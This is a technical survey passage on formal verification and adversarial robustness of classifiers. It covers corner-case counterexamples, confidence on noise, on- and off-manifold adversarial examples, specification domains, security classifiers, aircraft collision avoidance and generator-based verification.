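Solvers can favor counterexamples with extreme values because of how they search. Once the on or off state of every ReLU is fixed, the difference between two scores is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. This difference is largest at a corner of the box, where every feature with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every feature with a negative weight is at its lower bound. For example, in the original loan classifier, the score for "good" exceeds the score for "bad" by the most at income 1 and debt 0.

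In an image, this makes each pixel pure white or pure black, depending only on the sign of its weight. Neighbouring weights can have different signs, so an image at a corner of the input space can look like static. Scanned digits are also mostly black and white pixels, but their white pixels form connected strokes.

The other constraints in a query cut pieces off the box and create new corners, but most pixels at these corners still have extreme values. For a digit classifier with 20 ReLUs, fixing the ReLU states adds 20 linear constraints, and requiring a particular class to have the highest score adds nine more. At any corner of the remaining region, at most 29 pixels can have intermediate values, so at least 755 of the 784 are pure black or white. A robustness query about a pair of images has 58 such constraints, so at any corner of its region, at least 726 pixels are within ε of black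 or white in both images.

Counterexamples tend to have extreme values, but not always, because whether a solver returns a corner depends on its algorithm. The simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programs, moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. Other algorithms move through the interior and may stop there. A solver can also stop before reaching a corner if the task is to find any violation rather than the largest one.

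Searches that follow the network's gradient can have a similar tendency. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen class. The resulting images consistently had higher overall power (a measure of how strongly pixel values vary) than natural photographs. The researchers attribute this partly to the search itself, which tends to push features to their limits.

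### Why a confidence threshold does not exclude noise

The definitions of robustness with a confidence threshold ignore inputs about which the network is unsure. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks can be confident about unfamiliar inputs when the input space is unbounded. A threshold therefore may not remove most off-manifold counterexamples.

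Hein and colleagues studied what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many pieces with flat sides, and within each piece, each class's score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. As α grows, the point αx eventually enters one piece and stays there. The scores then change at constant rates, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others increases without limit, and the softmax confidence approaches 1. They proved that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a piece, a condition they consider very weak.

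The loan classifier is a simple example of the effect. The applicant at (0.60, 0.35) has a lead of 1 and a confidence of 0.73. Multiplying both features by 5 gives a lead of 5 and a confidence of 0.993. However, this raises the income to 3.0, which is outside the box, and confidence inside the box never exceeds 0.98. As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not cover bounded input spaces such as a set of images, so the evidence there has to come from experiments.

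In one experiment, researchers measured the average confidence of four networks on smoothed noise images. They then searched near each image, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3, for the version with the highest confidence. As remedies, they tried training the network to be unsure about noise and, separately, about the highest-confidence version found near each noise image.

| Training data | Test images | Plain noise | Optimised noise | Optimised noise, trained on noise | Optimised noise, trained on worst-case noise |
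|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

The first three columns of figures are for networks with ordinary training. The MNIST network is fairly unsure about plain noise, so testing it on random images would suggest that a threshold of 0.9 excludes them. The optimised noise is more relevant, because a verifier also searches for inputs that violate the property. On optimised noise, the average confidence rounds to 1.000 for all four networks, higher than on real test images.

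In another experiment, Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, then clipped the values back into the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received confidence above 95%. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. Clipping at that factor sets about 88% of the colour values to their maximum, so these images are close to corners of the box.

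Training on worst-case noise greatly reduced the networks' confidence on noise and hardly changed their error on real images, but it only covers the kinds of noise used in training. After this training, the house-number network still made confident predictions for half of the images in the clipping experiment, and the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on the unfamiliar photographs of CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.764. The low confidence figures for noise also come from searches, and a verifier might find confident noise that those searches missed.

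Salvatore and colleagues tested a threshold of 0.9 more directly. For each class of CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072 numbers, they collected images that a network assigned to the class with a confidence above 0.9. To measure how many directions these images spread in, they used

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of input features and each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the result is k. For a conventionally trained network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, against about 10 for real photographs of one class. The collected images look like noise.

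They repeated the test on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and counted an image as a match only if it scored at least twice as high as real photographs typically do. The images that matched a string of random letters spread in as many directions as those that matched "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the confident region of a single class fills nearly all of image space. Two classes cannot both have a confidence above 0.9 on the same image, so ten such regions cannot each fill most of the space. The searches also started from noise that already varies in every direction, and for ordinary networks they moved only a short way, so much of the spread in the collected images came from the starting points.

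The short distance matters because it means a typical noise image has a confident example of each class close by. If a noise image is within distance r of both a confident "cat" and a confident "truck", those two images are at most 2r apart, so they violate even the two-sided property for ε = 2r.

The activity-recognition network, however, has no such counterexamples at a threshold of 0.9. The two-sided proof covers its entire input box, including inputs that are only noise.

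### Certified robustness far from the data

Neither high confidence nor a certificate of local robustness shows that an input resembles real data. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem about confidence to certificates. If αx is so far out that its whole neighbourhood lies in a single piece of the network, and one class leads by a large enough margin, then every input in the neighbourhood gets that class, so the network is locally robust at αx.

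The loan classifier is locally robust at an applicant for every ε below half the difference between the applicant's income and debt. At (0.60, 0.35), this limit is 0.125. Multiplying both values by eight, to (4.80, 2.80), raises it to 1. Franco and colleagues found the same proportional growth when they scaled a real network's input, though they note that images cannot leave their box. Inside the loan classifier's box, the limit is highest at the same corner where confidence is highest.

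Franco and colleagues tested how much this matters for ordinary pictures by comparing certificates for familiar and unfamiliar images across a range of distances. For a conventionally trained digit classifier, the certifiable distance for a randomly chosen digit was larger than for a randomly chosen letter in about 82% of comparisons, and larger than for a picture of clothing in about 78%. The certificates therefore gave some information about whether an image was familiar.

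A traffic-sign network gave the opposite result. Its designers had trained it to give low confidence on unfamiliar photographs, and its confidence separated traffic signs from CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly. But the CIFAR-10 photographs usually had the stronger certificates, and a traffic sign was certifiable to a larger distance in only about 19% of comparisons. This is possible because the certificate guarantees that the class stays the same, not that the network's confidence in it is high. For traffic-sign networks trained in other ways, the traffic sign had the larger certified distance in 55% to 72% of comparisons, in most cases not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

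Certificates are more useful when the images are known to be familiar. In tests on traffic signs, requiring a small certified distance removed about 75% of the misclassified images and only about 11% of the correctly classified ones. Franco and colleagues therefore recommend combining certificates with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

### Are ordinary adversarial examples off the manifold?

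An ordinary adversarial example is a slightly altered real image, so it might seem more realistic than the noise from a global query. For years, a common explanation for why these images fool networks was that they too lie off the data manifold, where the network has had no training.

Stutz and colleagues tested this on artificial images of the letters A to J, made by shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting characters from 1,000 fonts. They knew the manifold because they had generated the images. They altered test images to cause misclassifications, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and then looked for the nearest image that the permitted transformations could produce from the same character. This was almost always the original test image, so the alterations were almost at right angles to the manifold. Results were similar on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold from each image's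 50 nearest neighbours.

The result is less surprising given the dimensions involved. With the font and letter fixed, the transformations have six degrees of freedom, while the images have 784 pixels. On average, only 6/784 of a random alteration's squared length, under 1%, would lie along the manifold. For the EMNIST approximation, the share would be at most 50/784, or about 6%. Almost any alteration chosen without regard to the data therefore leaves the manifold nearly at right angles, which explains why an unrestricted search by an attack or a verifier so rarely stays on it. For the same reason, the experiment does not show that networks are especially weak in those directions.

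Stutz and colleagues also searched on the manifold, by changing the settings of an image generator instead of the pixels. They required the altered image to remain more likely to belong to its original class than to any other. Such examples were much harder to find, and they involved meaningful changes such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. As the training data grew from 250 images to 40,000, the classifiers made fewer test errors and the searches on the manifold succeeded less often. Success rates for ordinary adversarial examples barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data.

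An earlier experiment shows that even a large random test can miss such errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search restricted to the spheres nevertheless found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

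They also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a classifier gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right in n dimensions, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23. Reducing the errors by a factor of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles the distance.

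The experiment shows that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold, but it is a poor model of images. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so a point can leave it only by moving straight in or out, whereas a handwritten digit can leave its manifold in hundreds of directions. The search also found no errors in the spaces it tried with fewer than 100 dimensions.

Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that the limit does not carry over to MNIST. They built an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. For a real network that misclassified 0.7% of digits, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of digits therefore does not force errors to be this close, and better training could in principle move them further away.

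*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) argues that on-manifold adversarial examples are more powerful than off-manifold ones. It compares ordinary attacks on the pixels with attacks that change an image generator's settings. The table gives accuracy under each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. "Adversarial" training includes ordinary adversarial examples in the training data.

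| Data | Training | Pixel attack | Generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Standard | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

For networks with standard training, the generator attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10. It was much stronger against every adversarially trained network, but those networks were trained to resist small changes to the pixels, and the generator attack can change them by any amount. The comparison shows that protection against one kind of attack does not transfer to the other, but not which kind of error is more common or closer to real images.

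To make the attacks comparable, Xiao and colleagues also limited the size of the change and restricted its direction. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 12% when changes followed the 500 directions in which real images vary most, and to 22% for the 500 in which they vary least. This is better evidence that realistic directions matter. But Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 20 dimensions for a class of CIFAR-10 photographs, far fewer than 500, so most images reached this way may still be unrealistic.

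### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that the division into "on" and "off" is too simple. *NatADiff* (2025) creates adversarial images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. In plots of the features that a network extracts from these images and from real photographs, made for 12 pairs of classes, the adversarial images formed clusters between the photographs of the true class and those of the attack's target class. This is partly by design, since the method steers the diffusion model towards the place where the two classes meet. But the result makes it plausible that some images look natural and belong clearly to neither class's manifold.

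Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because, for every class, the region where the classifier is confident comes close to every image, real or not. In a simplified model where this region is a randomly placed ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. They also point out that a lack of training off the manifold can't be the full explanation, because some adversarial examples lie on the manifold.

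Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the images that the more attack-resistant networks classified confidently spread in fewer directions and lay further from random noise. This agrees with the proposal but does not establish which property causes the other. Robustness could itself produce the pattern, because a robust network's prediction changes only when the image changes more, so a search that starts from noise must alter the image more and leaves less of the noise in it.

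Even for the most robust networks, the images they classified confidently spread in about 250 directions. Most still looked like noise, but some became recognisable in a few classes, such as deer and horses. Robust training may therefore make some of a verifier's counterexamples easier to interpret, although Salvatore and colleagues found their images by gradient search rather than with a verifier.

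## Which counterexamples should count

A global property is stated for all x and x′ in the input space. Real inputs are part of that space, so a proof of the property covers them even if we don't know where the data manifold is. But a counterexample may not involve real inputs. Two images of static with different classes prove that the property fails somewhere in the input space, but it may still hold for every pair of real images.

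The same reasoning applies to worst-case numbers. The Lipschitz constant of a score, for example, is a maximum over all pairs of inputs. Comparing fewer pairs can't raise that maximum, so the constant for real data is no larger than the constant for the whole box. The lowest confidence threshold at which a network is robust also can't rise when fewer inputs are compared. With the same tolerance, the threshold of 0.75 that Athavale and colleagues found for the German Credit network might be lower for real applicants alone, but not higher.

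An overstated number is safe to rely on but may be too large to be useful. For example, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's safe margin for a blackened 9-by-9 square typically exceeded the margin of every digit in the dataset.

### Where real data enter the definition

A counterexample to global robustness consists of two inputs, and a specification can require one or both of them to be realistic. Let P be the set of plausible inputs, however someone chooses to define it. The condition

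if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

can apply to three different sets of pairs:

- both inputs anywhere in the input space
- one input in P and its neighbour anywhere
- both inputs in P

Each set of pairs contains the next, so a proof for one specification also proves those below it, but not those above it.

The earlier one-dimensional classifier, which predicts A when x is at least 0 and B otherwise, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose real data lie only between −3 and −2 and between 2 and 3. If both inputs can be anywhere, the property fails for every ε, because two inputs on opposite sides of 0 can be arbitrarily close together. If one input must be real, the closest violation pairs the real input −2 with 0, so the property holds for every ε below 2. If both must be real, the closest violation pairs −2 with 2, so the property holds for every ε below 4.

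In that example, the score for A changes at the same rate everywhere. Suppose instead that it stays at −5 up to x = −0.5, rises in a straight line to 5 at x = 0.5, and stays there. Every input keeps its class, but the worst-case rate of change now depends on which pairs of inputs count.

| Pairs compared | Robust for | Largest change in score per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs anywhere | No ε | 10 |
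| One input real, neighbour anywhere | ε below 2 | 4 |
| Both inputs real | ε below 4 | 2.5 |

These constants produce different results under the abstention rule of Leino and colleagues. With a radius of 0.75, a constant of 10 means that the winning class must lead by more than 7.5. No input has a lead above 5, so the classifier abstains everywhere. With a constant of 4, the required lead is only 3, and the classifier gives every real input its usual class. This guarantee is valid for real inputs because the constant of 4 covers every neighbour a real input can have.

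The restriction helps here because the real data have a gap between the classes. If a connected set of plausible inputs contains both classes, plain robustness fails for every ε, just as it does on the whole box. Handwritten digits may have suitable gaps, if Brown and colleagues are right that the classes lie on separate manifolds. There is probably no such gap between classes of loan applicants, because incomes and debts vary continuously across the decision boundary. A useful loan classifier will therefore have realistic counterexamples to plain robustness, so it still needs a confidence threshold.

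In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) propose the specification with one plausible input as a new notion of global robustness. Their P is an upper density level set, meaning all inputs whose estimated probability density exceeds a threshold. They point out that a proof of this specification implies local robustness at every data point in P. Proving local robustness at each of those points does not prove the specification, because P also contains inputs outside the dataset.

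### Matching the specification to the threat

An attacker who alters a real image starts from a plausible input, but the result may not look like anything in the data. The specification with one plausible input fits this case. It also fits sensor noise, since the scene is real but the noisy reading may be unlike any earlier one. If two readings of a scene each differ from the noise-free reading by at most ε, the classifier must give both the same class as the noise-free reading, and therefore the same class as each other.

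Natural variation involves two plausible inputs, such as two photographs of one traffic sign taken a second apart. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that people hardly notice when an image shifts by one pixel, yet the change is large by the usual measures of distance. A proof for small ε may therefore exclude most natural variation.

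Other attackers have no starting image. Gilmer and colleagues give the examples of spammers who design an image from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter, and of a thief who can show anything to the camera of a stolen phone. The specification that allows both inputs to be anywhere fits these attacks most closely, but it is still not enough, because the thief needs only one input that the phone accepts, and a proof that nearby inputs get the same answer doesn't rule out such an input.

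Gilmer and colleagues also question how often attackers need small changes. They found no compelling real case in which the change has to be undetectable. For example, viewers of a pirated boxing match will accept a cropped picture, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes small, bounded changes to clean images as a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of real security problems.

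Even a counterexample that starts from a real image may not be an error. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, show a handwritten 0 that the verifier α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6, but the altered image does look like a 6. To estimate how common this is, they ran nine other digit classifiers on each altered image and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. For one network and a tolerance of 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples had an acceptable label. They then checked by hand and reclassified some cases in both directions, which brings the total to 79, or 11%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its own counts.) For a network that classifies small photographs, the same procedure gave 35 of 615, about 6%. By this standard, most of the counterexamples near real images were errors.

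### The argument for discounting

Abu Zaid and colleagues object that naive global verification checks a network on inputs that "do not occur in the real world and have no meaning". Xie and colleagues call counterexamples made of noise "arguably of little value". The argument for ignoring such counterexamples assumes that off-manifold inputs do not occur, that inputs that do not occur do no harm, and that removing the violations lowers accuracy or takes effort.

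### Whether the inputs really do not occur

The data can only show that an input has been absent or rare so far. This is a good guide to the future if nobody chooses inputs to cause trouble, the equipment works and the population stays the same.

Attackers violate the first of these conditions. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* points out that in most scenarios an attacker doesn't have to supply naturally occurring data. An attacker who knows that a proof covers only typical inputs has a reason to look for an atypical one.

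Faulty equipment can have the same effect by accident. The classifier in the earlier loan example has a leftover weight on an unused third feature, so a software fault that entered 0.4 for that feature could turn a "good risk" into a "bad risk". A verifier can find this weakness before the fault happens if it searches the whole box, but not if it is restricted to the training distribution.

Populations also change, so after a recession, this year's loan applicants may look implausible under a density estimate fitted to last year's applications. This problem arises constantly in malware detection, because the programs keep changing.

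A density threshold can also exclude real people. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve among 98% of applicants, and a bell curve of the same width but centred far away among the other 2%. The density at the centre of the small group is then 1/49 of that at the centre of the large one. If P is the densest region that contains 97% of applicants, everyone in it belongs to the large group. A fairness certificate for P would cover nobody in the small group, who may need protection most.

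### Whether the violations do no harm

The second premise is most convincing for static, because static has no correct class. Any harm then depends on what the surrounding system does with the classifier's answer. A postal sorting machine that receives a blank or garbled scan will still send the letter somewhere, unless it can reject the scan. Boetius and Leue note that the version of robustness with an abstain class tolerates instability on noise-only inputs and may therefore be preferable in some applications. The abstain class also gives the system a signal to act on, which a restricted proof does not.

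Rarity alone is a weak reason to dismiss a counterexample when a system makes many decisions. If one input in ten million triggers a violation, a service that handles 100 million inputs a day will produce about ten violations daily. Whether this is acceptable depends on the damage each one does.

Some unrealistic counterexamples are useful evidence even if they are harmless. For example, impossible pairs of records can reveal that a classifier uses a sensitive attribute directly. But realistic counterexamples are usually easier to interpret. The longer version of *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid and colleagues, 2024) compares counterexamples found with and without a density model. Abu Zaid and colleagues consider those found with the model more useful because they show images that the network assigns to a reasonable class but with too much confidence.

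### Whether repairs cost too much

Training on unrealistic examples sometimes protects a classifier against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on classifiers for text, botnet traffic and malware. They trained each classifier on examples altered without regard to the rules of its domain, then attacked it with examples altered in ways that followed those rules. For instance, the realistic malware attack had to modify actual program files.

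The unrealistic examples gave effective protection for botnet traffic, limited protection for text and essentially none for malware. Adding more of them didn't help where they had failed. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the direction and size of the changes to the inputs. Unrealistic examples helped when their changes were in roughly the same direction as the realistic attack's and about as large. For malware, the changes were in other directions and much smaller.

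Unrealistic examples can be preferable because they are faster to produce. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as the unrealistic ones to produce one example. For malware, a realistic example took about 45 seconds and an unrealistic one about 0.002 seconds. It can therefore be worth repairing a violation that nobody will encounter, if the repair also removes a harmful one. However, these experiments used examples near real data, and a verifier's counterexamples may be much further from it.

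### When attackers control the features

The whole box is arguably the right domain for security classifiers. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Yizheng Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker may deliberately choose inputs unlike those in the test data. They therefore require their properties to hold for all inputs, and base those properties on what each change would cost the attacker.

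Chen and colleagues call a feature low-cost if an attacker can give it any value without much time, effort or money. Spammers can easily change how many links a Twitter account posts, but followers are expensive. The researchers studied 6,125 advertisements on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers sold for more. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names.

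Their classifiers compute a suspicion score and flag an input as malicious when the score is at least 0. The table lists the five main properties.

| Property | Requirement for every pair of inputs |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature, with the others fixed, never lowers the score (or never raises it) |
| Stability | Setting a chosen feature to any value changes the score by at most a constant c |
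| High confidence | If the classifier flags an input with at least 98% confidence, changing low-cost features does not make it benign |
| Redundancy | The same, unless the attacker changes at least one feature in every one of several groups |
| Small neighbourhood | If no feature changes by more than ε standard deviations, the score changes by at most c × ε |

A useful classifier can satisfy all of these properties, because none requires every pair of nearby inputs to get the same class. The high-confidence property resembles the one-sided threshold of Athavale and colleagues, but it applies only to malicious verdicts and allows changes of any size to the low-cost features.

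Chen and colleagues use counterexamples to train classifiers. Their classifiers are sums of if-then rules, which are easier to verify exactly than neural networks. In one example, the classifier is meant to detect websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The verifier finds that a site with one background process gets a higher suspicion score than an otherwise identical site with three. The training program adds a constraint that rules out this result, retrains the classifier and runs the verifier again. It repeats this until the verifier proves the property or no classifier of that form can satisfy all the constraints.

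The table compares the results with ordinary decision-tree models that had no such training.

| Task and required properties | Malicious inputs caught, before → after | Harmless inputs flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mining websites, four properties together | 100% → 100% | 0.3% → 3.2% |
| Spam accounts, all five together | 87.0% → 81.6% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Spam links, stability only | 99.0% → 92.9% | 1.5% → 3.3% |
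| Spam links, high confidence only | 99.0% → 97.6% | 1.5% → 5.4% |

Chen and colleagues describe the losses as moderate, but more false alarms can be a serious problem when most inputs are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 links are spam, the classifier with the high-confidence property flags about 535 harmless links, compared with about 149 without it. Training also took longer, with a median of 25 minutes for mining websites, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with one minute for an ordinary model.

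The simpler alternatives also had problems. A spam-link classifier that ignored low-cost features caught only 79.9% of spam links. Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks on local versions of the properties, which apply only around training examples. For spam links, each of these networks violated every global property.

The box is still larger than the set of inputs an attacker can produce. For example, an account's age, total number of tweets and tweets per day depend on one another, so a spammer can't change just one of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues write such rules as constraints on the features and call an input feasible only if it satisfies them. An attacker can use any feasible input, however unlikely, so a proof limited to the data manifold leaves out inputs that matter. A proof for the whole box covers every feasible input, but a counterexample from the box may violate the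 constraints, so it has to be checked against them.

### When the inputs are a few physical quantities

In aircraft collision avoidance, almost any combination of inputs in the box could arise in flight, so this input space has no real equivalent of static. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list five continuous inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (up to 60,760 feet), its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft (up to 1,200 feet per second). The system chooses one of 45 networks according to its previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

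In a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, a robustness violation may only show where the advice changes from "turn left" to "do nothing", which has to happen somewhere. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes properties of a network's inputs and outputs as "only sanity checks", because they do not guarantee safety over time. The counterexamples that matter most are whole flights that end in a near-collision.

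Bak and Tran searched for such flights across the full range of inputs. They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. The system was unsafe if they reached a starting position outside the system's operating range. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They also assumed that sensors are perfect, turns are immediate and the other aircraft flies straight.

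The search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and the first ones were still near-collisions when replayed without the rounding. In one flight, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back.

Random testing rarely found such cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, Bak and Tran's 150 million simulations produced only about seven near-collisions. The protected aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in those near-collisions, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

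A defender of testing on likely inputs could reply that such encounters are rare and that the system may still prevent more collisions than it causes. Safety studies often measure this net effect by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran object that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Both the net effect and the number of collisions the system causes matter to a regulator, and an average over likely encounters can hide the collisions it causes.

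Bak and Tran then restricted the domain to encounters in which the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe there. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. An operator can enforce this restriction by keeping the aircraft within the speed range or switching the system off outside it, so the restriction doesn't depend on estimating which encounters are likely.

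Even when the whole box is the right domain, a robustness proof can miss a pair that matters. In another near-collision, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end. Just then, the other aircraft passed directly behind, where the recorded angle jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Angles near −π and π describe almost the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the box, so a robustness check that measures distance by the recorded angle would never compare them.

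## Restricting proofs to plausible inputs with generative models

To prove a property only for plausible inputs, a verifier needs a mathematical description of those inputs. A list of test images covers too few of them, and nobody can write down the data manifold. Several research groups have therefore used a generator, a neural network that learns from real examples to turn lists of numbers into new, similar examples.

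A generator G takes a list of numbers u, called the latent input, and returns an input G(u) for the classifier f. Connecting the two produces one larger network, which computes f(G(u)). A verifier can then try to prove that

for all u in U, f(G(u)) has the required property,

where U is a simple set, such as a box. Every input in the search now comes from the generator, so the verifier needs no separate test of plausibility. If it finds a violation at some u, running the generator on u gives the counterexample. The proof covers real inputs only to the extent that the generator can produce them.

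### One generator per digit

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, trained a separate generator G_c for each handwritten digit c. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, for every c,

P(class(f(G_c(u′))) = c for all u′ with ‖u − u′‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where u follows a normal distribution. The tolerance ε applies to the latent input and not to the pixels. A small step can therefore change many pixels at once, as a slightly different way of writing an 8 would.

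The allowance δ is needed partly because generators are imperfect. Five people looked at 100 generated digits and correctly identified 96. The other four were "rubbish" or misidentified, and failures on those should not count against a classifier.

Checking the definition was too slow in practice, because one robustness check took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, and a decent estimate would have needed tens of thousands of checks. At one minute each, 10,000 checks take a week. Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for violations, which they found in under a minute, and measured how often classifiers classified generated digits correctly.

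Eight classifiers all scored above 99% on the ordinary test set. They scored between 97.8% and 99.6% on digits from generators trained on the standard images, and between 92.8% and 97.7% on digits from generators whose training images also included rotated, slanted and shifted copies.

Fijalkow and Gupta argue that the choice of generator need not matter much. They trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection, with about 17,000 images of each digit per half, and got nearly the same results from both. But both halves came from the same source, and the drop of up to seven percentage points with rotated and shifted digits shows that the result depends heavily on the generator's training images.

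### Networks inside the specification

Xie and colleagues developed a more general method, a language called NESAL in which a property can refer to several networks. In their main example, f controls a car and g is a second network that detects stop signs:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Nobody knows how to define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so the network g takes the place of such a definition. Xie and colleagues call g a specification network.

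Their digit experiments used an autoencoder as the specification network, with the condition

if ‖x − g(x)‖ ≤ ε, then f has the required property at x.

Here g filters for images it can reconstruct instead of generating images, so the verifier still searches the whole input space. The tolerance ε has no direct probabilistic meaning. We can't tell from a value of 0.1 what share of real digits pass the filter, or what else passes it.

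The filter improved the counterexamples but did not lead to proofs. In 2,000 tasks, Xie and colleagues checked whether a small network was always confident about images that passed the filter, and the verifier found a counterexample every time. They had not trained the networks to have this property, so the result is little evidence of what better training could achieve.

### Searching the latent box of a decoder

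In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) put the generator directly in front of the network. They mostly used the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild images from them. These numbers, the decoder's latent inputs, roughly follow independent normal distributions with standard deviation 1, so the researchers let each one range from −c to c.

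With two latent inputs and c = 3, this box contains 99.5% of the latent distribution. With 512 latent inputs, the same c would cover only 25%, and c = 5 would cover 99.97%. But the corners of that larger box are five times as far from the centre as a typical sample from the distribution, so the decoder has had almost no training near them.

Toledo and colleagues tested 20 properties of a network that recognises clothing, running each test five times. One property required "sandal" to score higher than "shirt" whenever the network classified an image as a sneaker. No verifier proved any property without the decoder, but the verifier nnenum completed 25 proofs with it, a number that must include repeated runs of the same property. The decoder may not explain the whole difference, because nnenum also failed with a numerical error on many of the problems without the decoder.

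To measure realism, they used a larger VAE to reconstruct each counterexample and compared the result with the original. Adding the decoder raised the median similarity from under 0.1 to above 0.6. Most of the counterexamples found with the decoder scored higher than the median real test image. This is a reason to distrust the measure, since one VAE can probably reconstruct another's smooth output more easily than a real photograph.

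A proof over a decoder's output also covers only a thin set of images. The decoder behind the 25 proofs had two latent inputs, so the images it can produce form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. A real photograph of a shoe will almost never lie exactly on that surface. To cover real photographs, a proof would have to include every image within ε of the surface, and the photographs would have to be that close.

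The same method is common for networks that steer vehicles from camera images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains a generator to produce a realistic image for a given vehicle state and connects it to the controller. The combined network takes a few state variables as input instead of thousands of pixels, so existing tools can analyse how the vehicle moves over time. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls this approach the state of the art and notes that there is no established mathematical model of the images a system might encounter.

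### How VeriFlow describes likely inputs

The generator in *VeriFlow* is a flow F, an invertible neural network. Its latent space has the same dimension as the image space, and each image comes from exactly one latent vector. The flow's outputs are therefore not confined to a lower-dimensional surface, and it assigns a probability density to every image. Training adjusts F to turn a simple latent distribution into an approximation of the data distribution.

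For x = F(u), the density at x is

p(x) = p₀(u) / |det J(u)|,

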